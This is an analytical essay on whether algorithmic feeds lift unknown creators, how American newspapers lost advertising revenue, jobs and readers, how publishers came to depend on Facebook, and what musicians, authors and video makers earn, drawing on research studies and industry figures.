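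### Do feeds lift unknown accounts?

The best argument that things have changed is that some feeds choose posts for each user whether or not the user follows the person who made them. TikTok is the leading example, and YouTube's recommendations work similarly. The bloggers Shirky wrote about and Twitter's early users needed links or followers before anyone could find them. TikTok can show a stranger's video to some people, measure whether they watch it, and show it to more if they do. In principle, this lets newcomers compete despite others' early lead.

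In June 2020, TikTok users urged one another to book tickets for a Trump campaign rally in Tulsa and then stay away. Bandy and Diakopoulos (2020), in *#TulsaFlop*, collected more than 80,000 videos by 616 users who had taken part, including their videos on other subjects. One user with fewer than 20,000 followers got over 2 million plays for a Tulsa video, though none of that user's other videos had passed 100,000.

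Across all the videos, the rank correlation between a user's followers and a video's plays was 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. Followers helped but were far from decisive. The correlation between likes and plays was 0.86, but that doesn't show that likes cause plays, since videos that more people see also collect more likes.

Among the same videos, the top 1 per cent took 76 per cent of all plays, and 86 per cent had 1,000 plays or fewer. The typical user's Tulsa video got only 90 more plays than their usual video, while the average gain was 9,606 because a few users gained far more. The sample was not random and came from one political prank, but later work with much better samples shows a similar pattern.

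Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025), in *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, worked out how TikTok numbers its posts and used this to collect about 5 million videos, nearly all those still available from a single hour in April 2024. The average video had 2,533 views, but the most common view count was about 100, and 52 per cent of videos had no comments. A hundred views is more than the forty people who read the retired teacher's blog posts, so the feed may well have given her a larger audience, though for about twenty seconds at a time.

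Ryan McGrady, Ethan Zuckerman and colleagues drew a random sample of YouTube videos in 2023 by guessing their addresses. Fewer than 4 per cent of videos had 10,000 views or more, and these accounted for nearly 94 per cent of all views.

Figures like these don't show whether the feed made things better or worse. *Shorter Is Different* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) came closer by comparing two Chinese video platforms over the same two weeks of 2024. Kuaishou is a short-video app in which 90 per cent of viewing comes from algorithmic recommendations. Bilibili resembles the older YouTube, with longer videos that people click on. The researchers counted the views that each of 248 million Kuaishou videos and 4.7 million Bilibili videos received in its first seven days.

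Attention was more concentrated on Kuaishou than on Bilibili. The top 0.1 per cent of videos received 58.8 per cent of the views on Kuaishou, compared with 28.9 per cent on Bilibili, and 36 per cent of Kuaishou's videos had ten views or fewer, compared with 16 per cent of Bilibili's. But the same creator's results varied much more on Kuaishou, and creators whose videos usually did poorly had a better chance of a hit there than similar creators did on Bilibili. Chen and colleagues therefore call Kuaishou fairer to creators.

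That is good evidence that feeds lift some unknown accounts, but Chen and colleagues defined a hit broadly, as any video in the top 5 per cent, which on Kuaishou is about 12 million videos in a fortnight. Only one hit in fifty was also in the top 0.1 per cent, which took most of the views. Views are also easier to get on Kuaishou because videos start playing by themselves. And a better chance of one hit is different from an audience that comes back, which a reporter covering a town council would need.

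A feed that ignores follower counts may still favour videos that are already popular. For *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023), TikTok users gave researchers their viewing histories. The app seemed to limit videos from accounts these users followed, and they paid more attention to videos from strangers, probably because those videos were already popular.

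Feeds don't have to concentrate attention on a few posts. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility*, simulated a social network of 1,000 users over 30 days and compared rules for choosing each user's feed. Simulated users reacted to posts at random, so no post was better than any other. When the feed ranked posts by popularity, a few posts still got most of the exposure, and early reactions predicted later exposure almost perfectly. When it recommended what users with similar histories had liked, nearly every active post and every creator stayed in circulation.

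Limiting the popularity ranking mainly to accounts that people followed brought more posts into view but favoured creators who already had many connections. Real platforms mix such rules, and their users share tastes, so recommending by similarity usually favours popular items in practice as well. The simulation shows that the ranking rule can change whose posts people see even when quality plays no part, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect on TikTok or YouTube.

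Only the companies can measure that properly, because outsiders rarely see the posts that a feed left out. Lazovich, Belli and colleagues at Twitter (2022) began this work in *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, which proposes judging recommendation systems by how unequally they divide exposure among users.

Outsiders can still set up accounts and record what appears. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) did this on X during the 2024 American presidential election. Among the 20 accounts that X recommended most to politically neutral test accounts, right-leaning accounts made up 30 per cent of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13 per cent. The gap narrowed among the top 100 but didn't close. X's ranking formula could explain the gap, but so could right-leaning accounts posting more and drawing more reactions at the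 time. It is very hard to tell which from outside the company.

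## Who was paid, and who controlled the route to readers?

American newspapers lost about four fifths of their advertising revenue between 2005 and 2022, and three quarters of their jobs between 2005 and 2024. New online outlets have replaced only a small part of either. Social networks probably caused no more than about a quarter of the advertising loss, because most of it happened before Facebook sold much advertising. They had a larger effect on who controlled the route to readers. Publishers came to rely on Facebook for readers, and lost many of them when Facebook changed what it showed people.

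### Revenue and jobs

Barthel (2023), in *Newspapers Fact Sheet*, gives yearly revenue figures for American newspapers from 1956 to 2022.

| Year | Advertising revenue | Revenue from readers | Weekday circulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $23.5bn | $7.4bn | 63.3m |
| 2000 | $48.7bn | $10.5bn | 55.8m |
| 2005 | $49.4bn | $10.7bn | 53.3m |
| 2009 | $27.6bn | $10.1bn | 45.7m |
| 2014 | $22.1bn | $10.7bn | 40.4m |
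| 2022 | $9.8bn | $11.6bn | 20.9m |

Newspaper advertising revenue peaked in 2005 and had fallen by 80 per cent by 2022. Prices rose by about half over the same years, so the real loss was closer to 87 per cent. The revenue figures from 2013 onwards are estimates based on the accounts of a few publicly traded companies, which owned about 300 dailies in 2022. Family-owned weeklies may have done better or worse.

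Revenue from readers held up in dollars, and since 2020 it has exceeded advertising revenue. But much of the growth in paying readers went to a few national titles. Pew's circulation estimate fell by a fifth between 2019 and 2022, but it rose by a third when Pew included digital subscribers to the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal.

Online adverts did not replace the print advertising revenue that newspapers lost. They brought in about $4.6 billion in 2011 and $4.7 billion in 2022, and their share of newspapers' advertising revenue rose from 17 to 48 per cent mainly because the total shrank. Over the same period, American spending on all online advertising grew more than sixfold, according to the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body.

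US newspapers employed 365,460 people in 2005 and 91,550 in 2024, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in the *State of Local News Report* (Metzger, 2025), from Northwestern University's Medill journalism school. These totals include press operators, delivery staff and people who sell adverts, so a move from paper to screens would have eliminated many jobs even if every reporter had stayed.

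Newspapers did not keep their reporters, though. They employed 71 per cent of American reporters in 2005, but by 2024 they employed 29 per cent of nearly 42,000 journalists, or about 12,000 people. Other employers did not make up the difference. Between 2023 and 2024, newspapers cut more than 1,200 journalists' jobs and digital publishers cut more than 1,800, while television and radio together added fewer than 500.

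Medill's researchers reported in October 2026 that newspaper employment was still falling. That month The Blade, the daily in Toledo, Ohio, filed a notice that it would stop publishing on 31 December and lay off 116 people, according to Editor and Publisher's *Toledo Blade files notice of Dec. 31 closure* (2026).

Another estimate covers local journalists in every medium. *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026) gives 7.8 "local journalist equivalents" for every 100,000 residents, compared with about 40 journalists in 2002. Rebuild Local News, a coalition that campaigns for public support for local journalism, produces the index with Muck Rack, a company that keeps a database of journalists. They adjust the number for part-time work, how often people publish and whether their work is local.

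The 81 per cent fall that the index reports is a rough figure, because it compares a number of journalists with an adjusted measure. The index also changed its method in 2026 and advises care in comparing that year with the 8.2 it reported in 2025. It does show how thin coverage has become. In 77 per cent of counties, it found no article from the first three months of 2026 that was about education and named a local community.

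### Closures and news deserts

Published newspaper totals differ because researchers count different things. Medill counts a paper as a daily if it prints at least three times a week. It defines a news desert as a county with no locally based source of professional news. The 2005 figures below are from Metzger's report, and the 2026 ones are from the Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026).

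| Measure | 2005 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| All newspapers | 8,891 | about 5,400 (2026) |
| Dailies | 1,566 | nearly 900 (2026) |
| Weeklies and other non-dailies | 7,325 | 4,482 (2025) |
| News-desert counties | just over 150 | 238 (2026) |

Fortune (2025) reported that the number of newspapers had fallen from 7,325 to 4,490, which is close to Medill's count of non-dailies alone. Closure figures also depend on which papers are counted. Axios' *Independent newspapers disappear as private investment firms take over* (2025) gives 136 closures over 14 months, while Metzger's total of 148 for about the same period includes papers that merged.

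Between July 2025 and August 2026, 170 papers closed, a quarter more than Axios's figure, which also covered 14 months. Yet Medill's total fell only from 5,419 in 2025 to about 5,400. New papers, or papers the researchers hadn't known about, must have offset most of the closures, so changes in the yearly total are a poor measure of how many newsrooms shut.

The number of news deserts rose from 212 to 238 in a year, the largest yearly increase in at least five years. Medill Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) reports that the researchers also began covering commercial local television that year. This change can't have caused the increase, because counting more kinds of outlet can only reduce the number of counties that have none.

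Most of the closures behind this increase were of small and medium-sized papers. The price of newsprint rose by nearly 18 per cent in a year, and some owners retired without finding a buyer. Platforms had little direct part in either. They may have left these papers too weak to cope with higher costs, but that is hard to measure.

News deserts are also a misleading guide to where papers disappeared. Nearly 80 per cent of the deserts in 2025 were mainly rural counties, and they were poorer than the country as a whole. But almost 70 per cent of the papers lost since 2005 were in mainly urban counties, where chains merged many suburban titles. Those counties usually kept at least one outlet, so most don't count as deserts.

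A surviving paper may not cover much. The Southern Illinoisan still publishes daily online and prints three editions a week, but it has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. If the retired teacher's town were in that area, it would have a local paper, but probably nobody from the paper would be at the council meeting.

### The new outlets

Some people did start local news businesses online, as the optimists had hoped. Medill's researchers identified 287 start-ups between 2022 and 2026, including 75 in the latest year. But 170 newspapers closed over 14 months, so new outlets are appearing about half as fast as papers are closing.

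The new outlets are mostly in places that already had news. In 2025 Medill counted 695 stand-alone local news sites and 853 more in networks such as Axios. More than 90 per cent of digital-only sites were in metropolitan counties, and the counties with these sites tended to be richer and better educated than average. A site that depends on subscriptions, donations or grants needs people nearby who can pay. Foundations haven't corrected this, since 98 per cent of the money from the 10,000 largest journalism grants of the past five years went to organisations in urban areas.

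Some new outlets employ many reporters. The Baltimore Banner, which opened in 2022, has 100 journalists and 82,000 paying subscribers. Many others do little reporting. Patch had more than 11,000 neighbourhood sites in 2025, but Medill found original local reporting on only 535 of them. Nearly all the rest were newsletters assembled from other people's stories.

### Where the advertising went

Newspapers were losing readers before most people had heard of the web. Weekday circulation peaked in 1984 and fell by 16 per cent by 2005, while the population grew by a quarter. Advertising revenue doubled over the same years. So the loss of readers can't by itself explain the timing of the later collapse in advertising, though it left papers with fewer subscribers to fall back on.

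Newspapers first lost classified adverts, the small paid notices for jobs, cars and flats, which brought in about 40 per cent of their advertising revenue in 2000. Classified revenue fell from $17.3 billion in 2005 to $5.6 billion in 2010, according to the newspapers' trade association. That fall was about half of all the advertising revenue that papers lost in those five years. Many of the notices moved to specialist sites such as Monster for jobs and Autotrader for cars.

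The best evidence concerns Craigslist, a website where most classified ads are free. It began in San Francisco in 1995 and expanded gradually from 2000, reaching 115 places by 2005 and 331 by 2008. This gradual expansion let economists compare newspapers in places that had a local Craigslist with newspapers in places that did not yet have one. For example, if the first group cut its staff by 10 per cent and the second by 4 per cent, economists would attribute the six-point difference to Craigslist, provided that staffing would otherwise have changed at the same rate in both groups.

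Seamans and Zhu (2010), in *Technology Shocks in Multi-Sided Markets*, used this method to study prices. They also compared papers with a classified adverts manager, a sign that they relied on classifieds, with papers without one. According to Seamans's summary, *New Research Looks at Craigslist’s Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers*, papers that relied on classifieds cut their classified rates by 20.7 per cent, raised subscription prices by 3.3 per cent and lost 4.4 per cent of their circulation.

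Seamans and Zhu estimated that buyers of classified adverts saved $5 billion between 2000 and 2007, about 1.3 per cent of the $376 billion that American newspapers earned from advertising in those years. The estimate stops before Craigslist's later expansion had much time to take effect.

In *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2021) studied how Craigslist affected newsrooms. They digitised yearbooks that listed the staff of more than 1,500 dailies from 1995 to 2010. About 45 per cent of the papers never had a local Craigslist in that period and served as a comparison group. Craigslist tended to arrive earlier in places with more people and better internet access, so they controlled for both. With those controls, the date of its arrival was unrelated to how well the local papers had been doing.

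After Craigslist arrived, newspapers cut about 1.2 jobs on average, or 6 per cent of the staff listed in the yearbooks. Papers that relied on classifieds cut 14 per cent. The average paper listed only about 20 jobs, so the yearbooks evidently covered managers and senior journalists and left out most other employees. The economists found no effect on the number of newspapers, so Craigslist seems to have reduced staffing without closing papers, at least by 2010.

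Newspapers cut editors who covered politics more than those who covered sport or entertainment. In the 2021 version of the study by Djourelova, Durante and Martin, mentions of local members of Congress fell by about 30 per cent. The version published in the Review of Economic Studies (2025) reports the same kind of decline. Butts (2025), in *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization*, reports a 12 per cent fall for politicians competing in local congressional races, so the size of the effect depends on the version and perhaps on who counts as a local politician.

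Djourelova and colleagues also tested the optimists' expectation that people would find news elsewhere as newspapers weakened. They found no increase in online news reading, or in the use of radio, television or national papers, that would have made up for the lost readers. But their browsing data covered 100 websites that a research firm had classed as news in 2002, so readers who moved to a neighbour's blog would not have shown up.

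Both studies probably understate the total effect of online classifieds, because their method subtracts any change that affected every paper at once, and sites such as Monster were available nationwide. The results are good evidence that losing classified revenue led papers to cut political reporting, but much weaker evidence of how much of the national job loss online classifieds caused.

### How much was due to social networks?

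Facebook opened to everyone in September 2006, so economists can't compare counties that had it with similar counties that did not, as they could with Craigslist. The timing of the losses still sets a rough limit on how much of them Facebook could have caused.

Newspapers' yearly advertising revenue fell by $39.7 billion between 2005 and 2022, and $23.6 billion of that fall had happened by 2010. Facebook's worldwide advertising revenue in 2010 was less than $1.9 billion. Google's was about $28 billion, which made it a serious rival, although much of its revenue came from abroad or from small businesses that had never bought newspaper adverts. The recession of 2008 and 2009 also reduced newspapers' advertising revenue, which did not recover as it had within a few years of the 2001 recession.

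Facebook became a much bigger competitor after 2010 because it could show an advert to, say, engaged women within twenty miles of a shop, which a newspaper could not do. If every dollar Facebook earned in 2010 had come from American newspapers, and social networks had also caused half of the $16.1 billion that papers lost afterwards, social networks would account for about $10 billion, or a quarter of the papers' total loss before and after 2010. Both assumptions are generous, since Google has always sold more advertising than Facebook.

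Butts's account of the Craigslist research suggests that the losses compounded one another. Papers that had lost their classifieds got worse, which drove away readers, and then Google and Facebook took the display adverts, the larger ones beside articles. On that view, dividing the blame is slightly artificial. But most American newspapers would have lost most of their advertising even without social networks.

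Blogs and amateur reporting explain even less of newspapers' loss of advertising, because few of them sold much of it. Keen warned that free work by amateurs would crowd out paid experts, but newspaper journalists lost their pay mainly because websites that employed no reporters were better places to advertise used cars and rentals. Gillmor foresaw that threat but underestimated it.

### How publishers came to depend on Facebook

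A platform can leave publishers dependent on it without anyone planning to harm them. It first sends them readers for free, and they hire staff and choose stories to suit it. Later the platform changes its ranking or terms for its own reasons, and the publishers lose readers while still paying those staff.

Suppose a news site gets 10 million visits a month, 4 million of them through Facebook, and has hired five people to write stories that do well there. If visits from Facebook fall by two thirds, the site loses 27 per cent of its total visits and perhaps the same share of its advertising income. Facebook loses very little, because news is a small part of what its users look at.

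Facebook began sending publishers many readers around 2013, when it reported that its referral traffic to media sites (visits through its links) had risen by more than 170 per cent in a year. By mid-2015 it supplied about 43 per cent of referral traffic to the several hundred publishers using the analytics service Parse.ly, while Google supplied 38 per cent.

Publishers had an early warning that Facebook could cut their traffic. Upworthy, a site that wrote headlines for people to share, had nearly 90 million visitors in November 2013. Facebook then adjusted its ranking to favour what it considered higher-quality articles, and two months later Upworthy had fewer than 50 million. Other publishers could dismiss the drop as something Upworthy deserved.

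In May 2015 Facebook launched Instant Articles, which put publishers' stories inside its own app so that they loaded faster. Publishers kept all the revenue from adverts they sold themselves and 70 per cent from those that Facebook sold for them. But readers no longer reached the publishers' own sites, where publishers could ask them to subscribe. On one day in January 2018 the Tow Center checked the Facebook pages of 72 early partners and found that more than half had posted no Instant Articles. Facebook closed the format in 2023.

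Facebook's push into video did more damage. In 2016 it agreed to pay nearly 140 media companies and celebrities more than $50 million in total to make live video, the Wall Street Journal reported. That September it admitted that for up to two years it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos by 60 to 80 per cent, because it had left out anyone who watched for less than three seconds.

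Several publishers laid off writers to make more video. Mic, a news site for young adults, laid off 25 people for this reason in August 2017. In November 2018, after Facebook cancelled a news programme it was paying Mic to make, Mic laid off most of its staff and was sold for about $5 million, having raised roughly $60 million from investors. Some of these companies would probably have failed anyway, because they were spending investors' money on free journalism. It isn't clear how much the faulty viewing figures influenced any one decision.

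Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced in January 2018 that the feed would favour posts from friends and family over those from businesses and the media. He expected news to fall from about 5 per cent of what people saw to about 4 per cent. LittleThings, a site that published uplifting stories and employed about 100 people, closed the following month. It blamed the change, which it said had cut its unpaid Facebook traffic by three quarters.

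Slate, an online magazine, reported that its visits from Facebook fell 87 per cent, from 28 million in January 2017 to fewer than 4 million in May 2018, and part of that decline came before the announcement. Like the retired teacher, publishers often can't tell which change in a ranking formula reduced their readership.

Facebook later sent publishers even less traffic. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, followed 792 news and media sites using figures from Chartbeat, another analytics service. Facebook sent these sites about 1.3 billion page views in March 2018 and 561 million in March 2024. The steepest part of the fall was recent, with Chartbeat data published by the Reuters Institute showing a 48 per cent drop in traffic from Facebook to news sites in 2023 alone.

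### Canada's experiment

Canada passed a law in June 2023 requiring the largest platforms to bargain with news publishers over payment. Meta, Facebook's parent company, objected that publishers posted the links themselves and benefited from them. Google eventually agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Meta has instead blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada since August 2023.

Researchers at the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian university project, studied the first year of the block. Canadian outlets lost 85 per cent of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram. They did not make up the loss on other social networks, so their engagement across all the networks studied fell by 43 per cent. About 30 per cent of local outlets stopped posting on social media altogether. Only 22 per cent of Canadians knew about the block.

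Those figures measure reactions on social media rather than visits or income, so they don't show how much money the outlets lost. Firms that track app use found that Canadians used Facebook about as much in the weeks after the block began as they had before. Publishers have little bargaining power if a company can remove a country's news and keep its users.

Meta has since brought some publisher content back. In January 2025 it said it would lift its 2021 limits on posts about politics and social issues. In December 2025 it signed agreements with CNN, Fox News, USA Today, Le Monde and others that let its AI assistant draw on their articles and link to them. The first change gives publishers some reach and the second pays some of them, but both happened because Meta's own plans changed.

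### Platforms ahead of publishers' sites

The Reuters Institute's 2026 Digital News Report found that platforms had overtaken publishers' own sites and apps as a way of getting news, by 54 per cent of respondents to 51 per cent. Many people use both, and someone who taps a newspaper's link on Facebook may reasonably count it as either. The three-point gap is also small for this kind of survey, but the long-term trend has been in the same direction.

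A publisher can change its home page, email its subscribers and charge for access. It can do very little of that on TikTok or Instagram, where it may earn nothing from people who watch a clip without clicking. Publishers' own sites are also losing visits. Monthly page views on 100 of the largest American newspapers' sites fell by more than 45 per cent in the four years to 2025, partly because of AI summaries in search results, and only 11 of the papers gained readers. Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) puts the latest fall in traffic to local papers' sites at 50 per cent.

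### Did publishers choose this?

Platforms' defenders say publishers gained from the platforms and chose to depend on them. The evidence supports much of this. Meta estimated that Facebook had sent Canadian publishers 1.9 billion clicks in a year, worth C$230 million in free marketing. Economists commissioned by Meta found that publishers themselves had posted the links behind more than 90 per cent of views of news links on Facebook. Meta had an interest in both figures, but nobody seriously disputes that publishers chose to put their stories on Facebook.

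Better evidence of the benefit comes from cases where Google's links disappeared. Google News closed in Spain in December 2014 because a new law required it to pay for excerpts. Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jenő Pál compared people who had used it with similar people who had not, and found that the former users read about 20 per cent less news and viewed 10 per cent fewer pages on publishers' sites. Small publishers bore most of the loss, while large ones saw no significant change in total traffic.

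In Germany that same autumn, the publisher Axel Springer stopped Google from showing excerpts of its articles. It reversed the decision after two weeks because traffic from Google's search results had fallen by 40 per cent and traffic from Google News by 80 per cent.

These cases show that platforms sent publishers, especially small ones, readers they would not otherwise have had. So a publisher that lost its Facebook visitors in 2018 was not necessarily worse off than if Facebook had never sent any. Its real losses were the money it had spent adapting to Facebook and perhaps its readers' habit of coming directly to its site.

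It is harder to say whether publishers chose to depend on platforms. *The Power of Platforms* (2022), by Rasmus Kleis Nielsen and Sarah Anne Ganter, draws on interviews with publishers and platform staff. It describes news organisations that worried about relying on platforms but used them anyway because the opportunities were immediate and rivals were already taking them. Each publisher could have stayed away, but that would not have changed how Facebook ranked posts or brought readers back to the publisher's home page. It would mostly have left more room for competitors.

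Some publishers limited the risk of relying on social networks. The New York Times was a launch partner for Facebook's Instant Articles but later withdrew, and it focused on subscriptions. By 2025 it had more than 12 million subscribers, including people who pay for its games and recipes. BuzzFeed relied on social networks for longer. When it closed its news division in 2023, its chief executive, Jonah Peretti, admitted he had been slow to accept that platforms would not provide the readers or the money to support free journalism made for social media.

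Large publishers also got better terms. Starting in 2019, Facebook paid some American publishers to appear in a separate news section, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the New York Times received more than $20 million a year. Most local papers received far less. In 2022 Meta told the American publishers that it would not renew the payments, and in 2024 it closed the news section in the United States.

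## How did musicians, authors and video makers fare in the same years?

Music, books, films and video fit the optimists' predictions better than news does. Far more people released work, and some of the hits came from people whom established companies would probably have turned down. Self-employed creative workers in the United States together took in 1.5 times as much in 2016 as in 1997, but their number doubled, so the average fell by a fifth. Only a small minority of people who upload to YouTube or Spotify earn much from it.

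### The long-tail dispute

In *The Long Tail* (2004), Chris Anderson, then editor of the technology magazine Wired, argued that entertainment was moving from hits to niches. A shop has to fill its shelves with things that sell often, but an online store can list everything. It can therefore also make money from the long tail, the many titles that each sell little but together may make up a sizeable share of sales.

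His evidence came from companies with very large catalogues. The average Blockbuster video shop carried fewer than 3,000 DVDs, while a fifth of Netflix's rentals came from outside its 3,000 most popular titles, according to a summary on the blog ecmarchitect (2004). Rhapsody, an online music service, streamed each of its top 400,000 tracks at least once a month. In his 2006 book, Anderson predicted that niche products together would eventually outsell the hits, because people would find things closer to their own tastes.

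Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School checked this against sales records in *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?* (2008). She also looked at three months of plays by 60,000 Rhapsody subscribers, who could choose from more than a million tracks. The top 10 per cent of tracks got 78 per cent of the plays, and the top 1 per cent got 32 per cent.

Elberse and a colleague followed weekly sales of about 5,500 home videos from 2000 to 2005. The number of titles selling only a few copies in a given week almost doubled, but the number selling none quadrupled. The number of titles that made up the top tenth of sales fell by more than half. Elberse concluded that the tail of slow-selling titles was getting longer and flatter, while hits mattered more than before.

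Her data also cast doubt on the idea that some audiences have a special taste for obscure titles. At Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post, customers who had tried any of the most obscure titles rented an average of 50 titles in six months, compared with 20 for customers who had rented a popular title. The first group still rented more hits than obscure films, and customers gave the obscure films lower ratings.

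Anderson (2008), in *Excellent HBR piece challenging the Long Tail*, accepted Elberse's analysis but not her definitions. He defined the "head" of the market as whatever the largest physical retailer stocked, which he took to be Wal-Mart's 10,000 or so tracks. Those tracks made up about 1 per cent of Rhapsody's catalogue and 32 per cent of its plays, so the other 68 per cent of plays belonged to the tail.

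His objection to percentages is fair, since the top 1 per cent grows with the catalogue, but his own figure depends heavily on which shop is used for comparison. Elberse notes that the largest music stores stocked about 15,000 albums, or 150,000 tracks at ten tracks each. If such a store had stocked exactly the tracks that Rhapsody's subscribers played most, less than 22 per cent of plays would have gone to tracks it did not carry.

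Later sales figures support Elberse's view of music. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2016), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, found that tracks outside the top 100,000 made up under 5 per cent of American digital track sales in 2011. For books, an earlier study put the share outside the top 100,000 titles at about 40 per cent in 2000. People buying single tracks may be less adventurous than Rhapsody's subscribers, who could try new tracks at no extra charge. Anderson was right that people would use a bigger catalogue, but hits did not fade as he expected.

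### How cheap tools produced new hits

The economist Joel Waldfogel thinks people benefit from access to more existing works, but benefit much more from works that would never have been made without cheap tools. His *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age* (2017) cites an industry estimate that a record label spent about $1 million to launch a new artist's album. By then, an artist with a microphone and a laptop could put a song on iTunes for about $10.

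In his argument, a label, publisher or studio guesses how much a project will earn and backs it if the guess exceeds the cost. When costs fall, projects with lower guesses go ahead too. If the guesses were perfect, all the added projects would sell less than the weakest work already worth releasing, and audiences would gain little. But gatekeepers guess badly, and only about 5 to 10 per cent of new creative products earn back their costs. So some of the added projects turn out to be hits.

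Suppose nine bands have albums that would sell 100, 60, 40, 20, 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1 thousand copies, and a label can afford to release three. With perfect foresight, it would pick the top three, and releasing the other six as well would add 41,000 sales. A label with ordinary judgement might pick the albums that would sell 100, 20 and 5 thousand. Releasing the other six would then add 116,000 sales, nearly three times as many, because the label had rejected the albums that would sell 60 and 40 thousand.

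Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated the size of this effect for recorded music, where the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008. They used 2011 sales of digital tracks in 17 countries to work out how much buyers liked each song. They then forecast how well new American releases would do, using information a label could have beforehand, such as the artist's past sales, genre and record company. The forecast explained about a third of the variation in how well the songs did.

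To reverse the tripling of releases, they removed two thirds of the 2011 releases from the model. Removing the songs forecast to sell worst reduced consumer surplus, the value listeners get beyond what they pay, by $10.1 million. Removing the songs that actually sold worst reduced it by only $0.5 million. The gain from extra releases was almost 20 times as large as the gain from extra shelf space.

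That ratio of 20 falls quickly if labels forecast better than the model. It drops to 13 with a forecast that fits the 2011 data more closely, and to 7.6 with one that explains 43 per cent of the variation instead of 32. An executive who has heard the demo probably has more information than the model uses, so 20 looks too high to me as an estimate of what labels missed.

The gain from all the extra songs released since 2000 was also small in dollars, at about $43 million in 2011, or 0.6 per cent of what Americans spent on recorded music that year.

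If the argument is right, works that gatekeepers would have refused should make up a growing share of successes. The table gives Waldfogel's figures for that share. Its last column compares the gain from extra releases with the gain from extra shelf space, using the music estimate and similar ones in Waldfogel's *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets* (2022).

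| Medium | Measure of outsiders' success | Earlier | Later | Gain from releases ÷ gain from shelf space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Independent labels' share of top-selling albums | 12% (2000) | 35% (2010) | about 20 |
| Films | Independents' share of cinema and DVD revenue | 20% (2000) | about 40% (2012) | 3.8 |
| Books | Self-published works' share of bestsellers | 0% (2007) | over 10% (2014) | 8.6 |
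| Television | Share of top-rated shows from outside the main networks and HBO | under 10% (1970) | about 75% (2010) | 12.9 |

Outsiders clearly gained in all four, but "independent" does not mean amateur. Some independent labels handle well-known bands, and some successful acts may have chosen an independent label over a major one that would have signed them. Self-published books are the clearest case, since most of their authors had no publisher. These books made up more than 40 per cent of romance bestsellers by 2014.

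Elberse had found the opposite for music, with independent artists losing share among the more popular titles. Waldfogel's count of the best-selling albums over a decade is a better guide to who had the hits than Elberse's random sample of 3,300 artists over little more than two years.

The new work also seems to have been at least as good as the old. American revenue from recorded music fell by more than half after 1999, yet critics' lists of the best albums showed no decline in quality. After adjusting for the music's age, radio play and sales were higher for music released after 1999 than for music from the 1990s. Waldfogel told the American Economic Association that the golden age might be partly temporary, because authors were releasing a backlog of unpublished books and Netflix and Amazon were spending heavily to compete with each other.

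### What the makers earned

The best official evidence on earnings comes from American tax returns. Waldfogel's 2022 study uses them to count self-employed people who took in at least $1,000 a year from the arts, publishing, film or sound recording. From 1997 to 2016, their number rose from about half a million to a million, and their total receipts rose from about $16 billion to $24 billion after inflation. Average receipts fell from $30,000 to about $24,000, and the whole drop had happened by 2009. Receipts are counted before expenses, so actual earnings were lower.

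Lower average earnings don't necessarily mean that established artists became poorer. Census surveys of musicians, writers, actors and photographers show that earnings held fairly steady in the middle and at the top but fell a lot at the bottom, as one would expect if many people with small or part-time incomes joined. But the surveys don't follow the same people over time, so they can't rule out that some professionals lost work to the newcomers.

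Nobody outside YouTube knows how income is spread among its channels, but researchers have measured views. In the random sample that McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) drew for *Dialing for Videos*, fewer than 4 per cent of videos had 10,000 views or more. Ethan Zuckerman, one of the researchers, calculated in *How big is YouTube?* that a guessed address would lead to a video about once in 18.4 billion tries if the site held a billion videos. The team found shortcuts that made the search about 32,000 times as efficient, and collected more than 10,000 videos.

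*TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tool built on newer samples. A video with 150 views ranks above about two thirds of YouTube videos, and one with 1,000 views is in the top tenth. If YouTube paid a channel $3 per thousand views, a video with 1,000 views would earn $3, and a channel would need 10 million views a year to earn $30,000. In practice most uploaders earn nothing, because YouTube shares advertising money only with channels above a minimum number of subscribers and amount of viewing. Zheng and colleagues expect economists who use their data to find that "not very many" uploaders could make an income.

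These figures count videos rather than channels, and many uploaders never wanted an audience. *One Platform, Four Languages* (McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, 2025) puts YouTube's total at almost 15 billion videos, including family birthdays, homework assignments and school board meetings. Nobody has good figures for the share of people who try to earn a living on YouTube and fail, but it must therefore be smaller than the share of videos that almost nobody watches.

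Spotify publishes more about income, but all of its figures are self-reported. It says it paid the music industry more than $11 billion in 2025, about half of it for independent artists and labels, and that more than 13,800 artists generated at least $100,000 each. Music Business Worldwide's *80 artists generated $10M+ each from Spotify last year* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 of them passed $1 million and 80 passed $10 million.

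If every artist had generated only the minimum for their tier, those 13,800 would have generated about $3.4 billion, or 31 per cent of the total, so their real share must be higher. Spotify paid this money to whoever held the rights. An artist who releases their own music keeps most of it, while one with a traditional label contract may receive a small fraction.

Spotify's most encouraging figure is for the artist ranked 100,000th, who generated more than $7,300 in 2025, compared with about $350 in 2015, MusicRadar reported. That is a twentyfold rise, and Spotify's total payments grew only about half as fast, so money did reach further down the ranking. Some of the increase must have replaced income from CDs and downloads, though. Spotify also counts around 10 million people who have uploaded at least one track, so the 100,000th artist is in the top 1 per cent and still can't live on this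 income.

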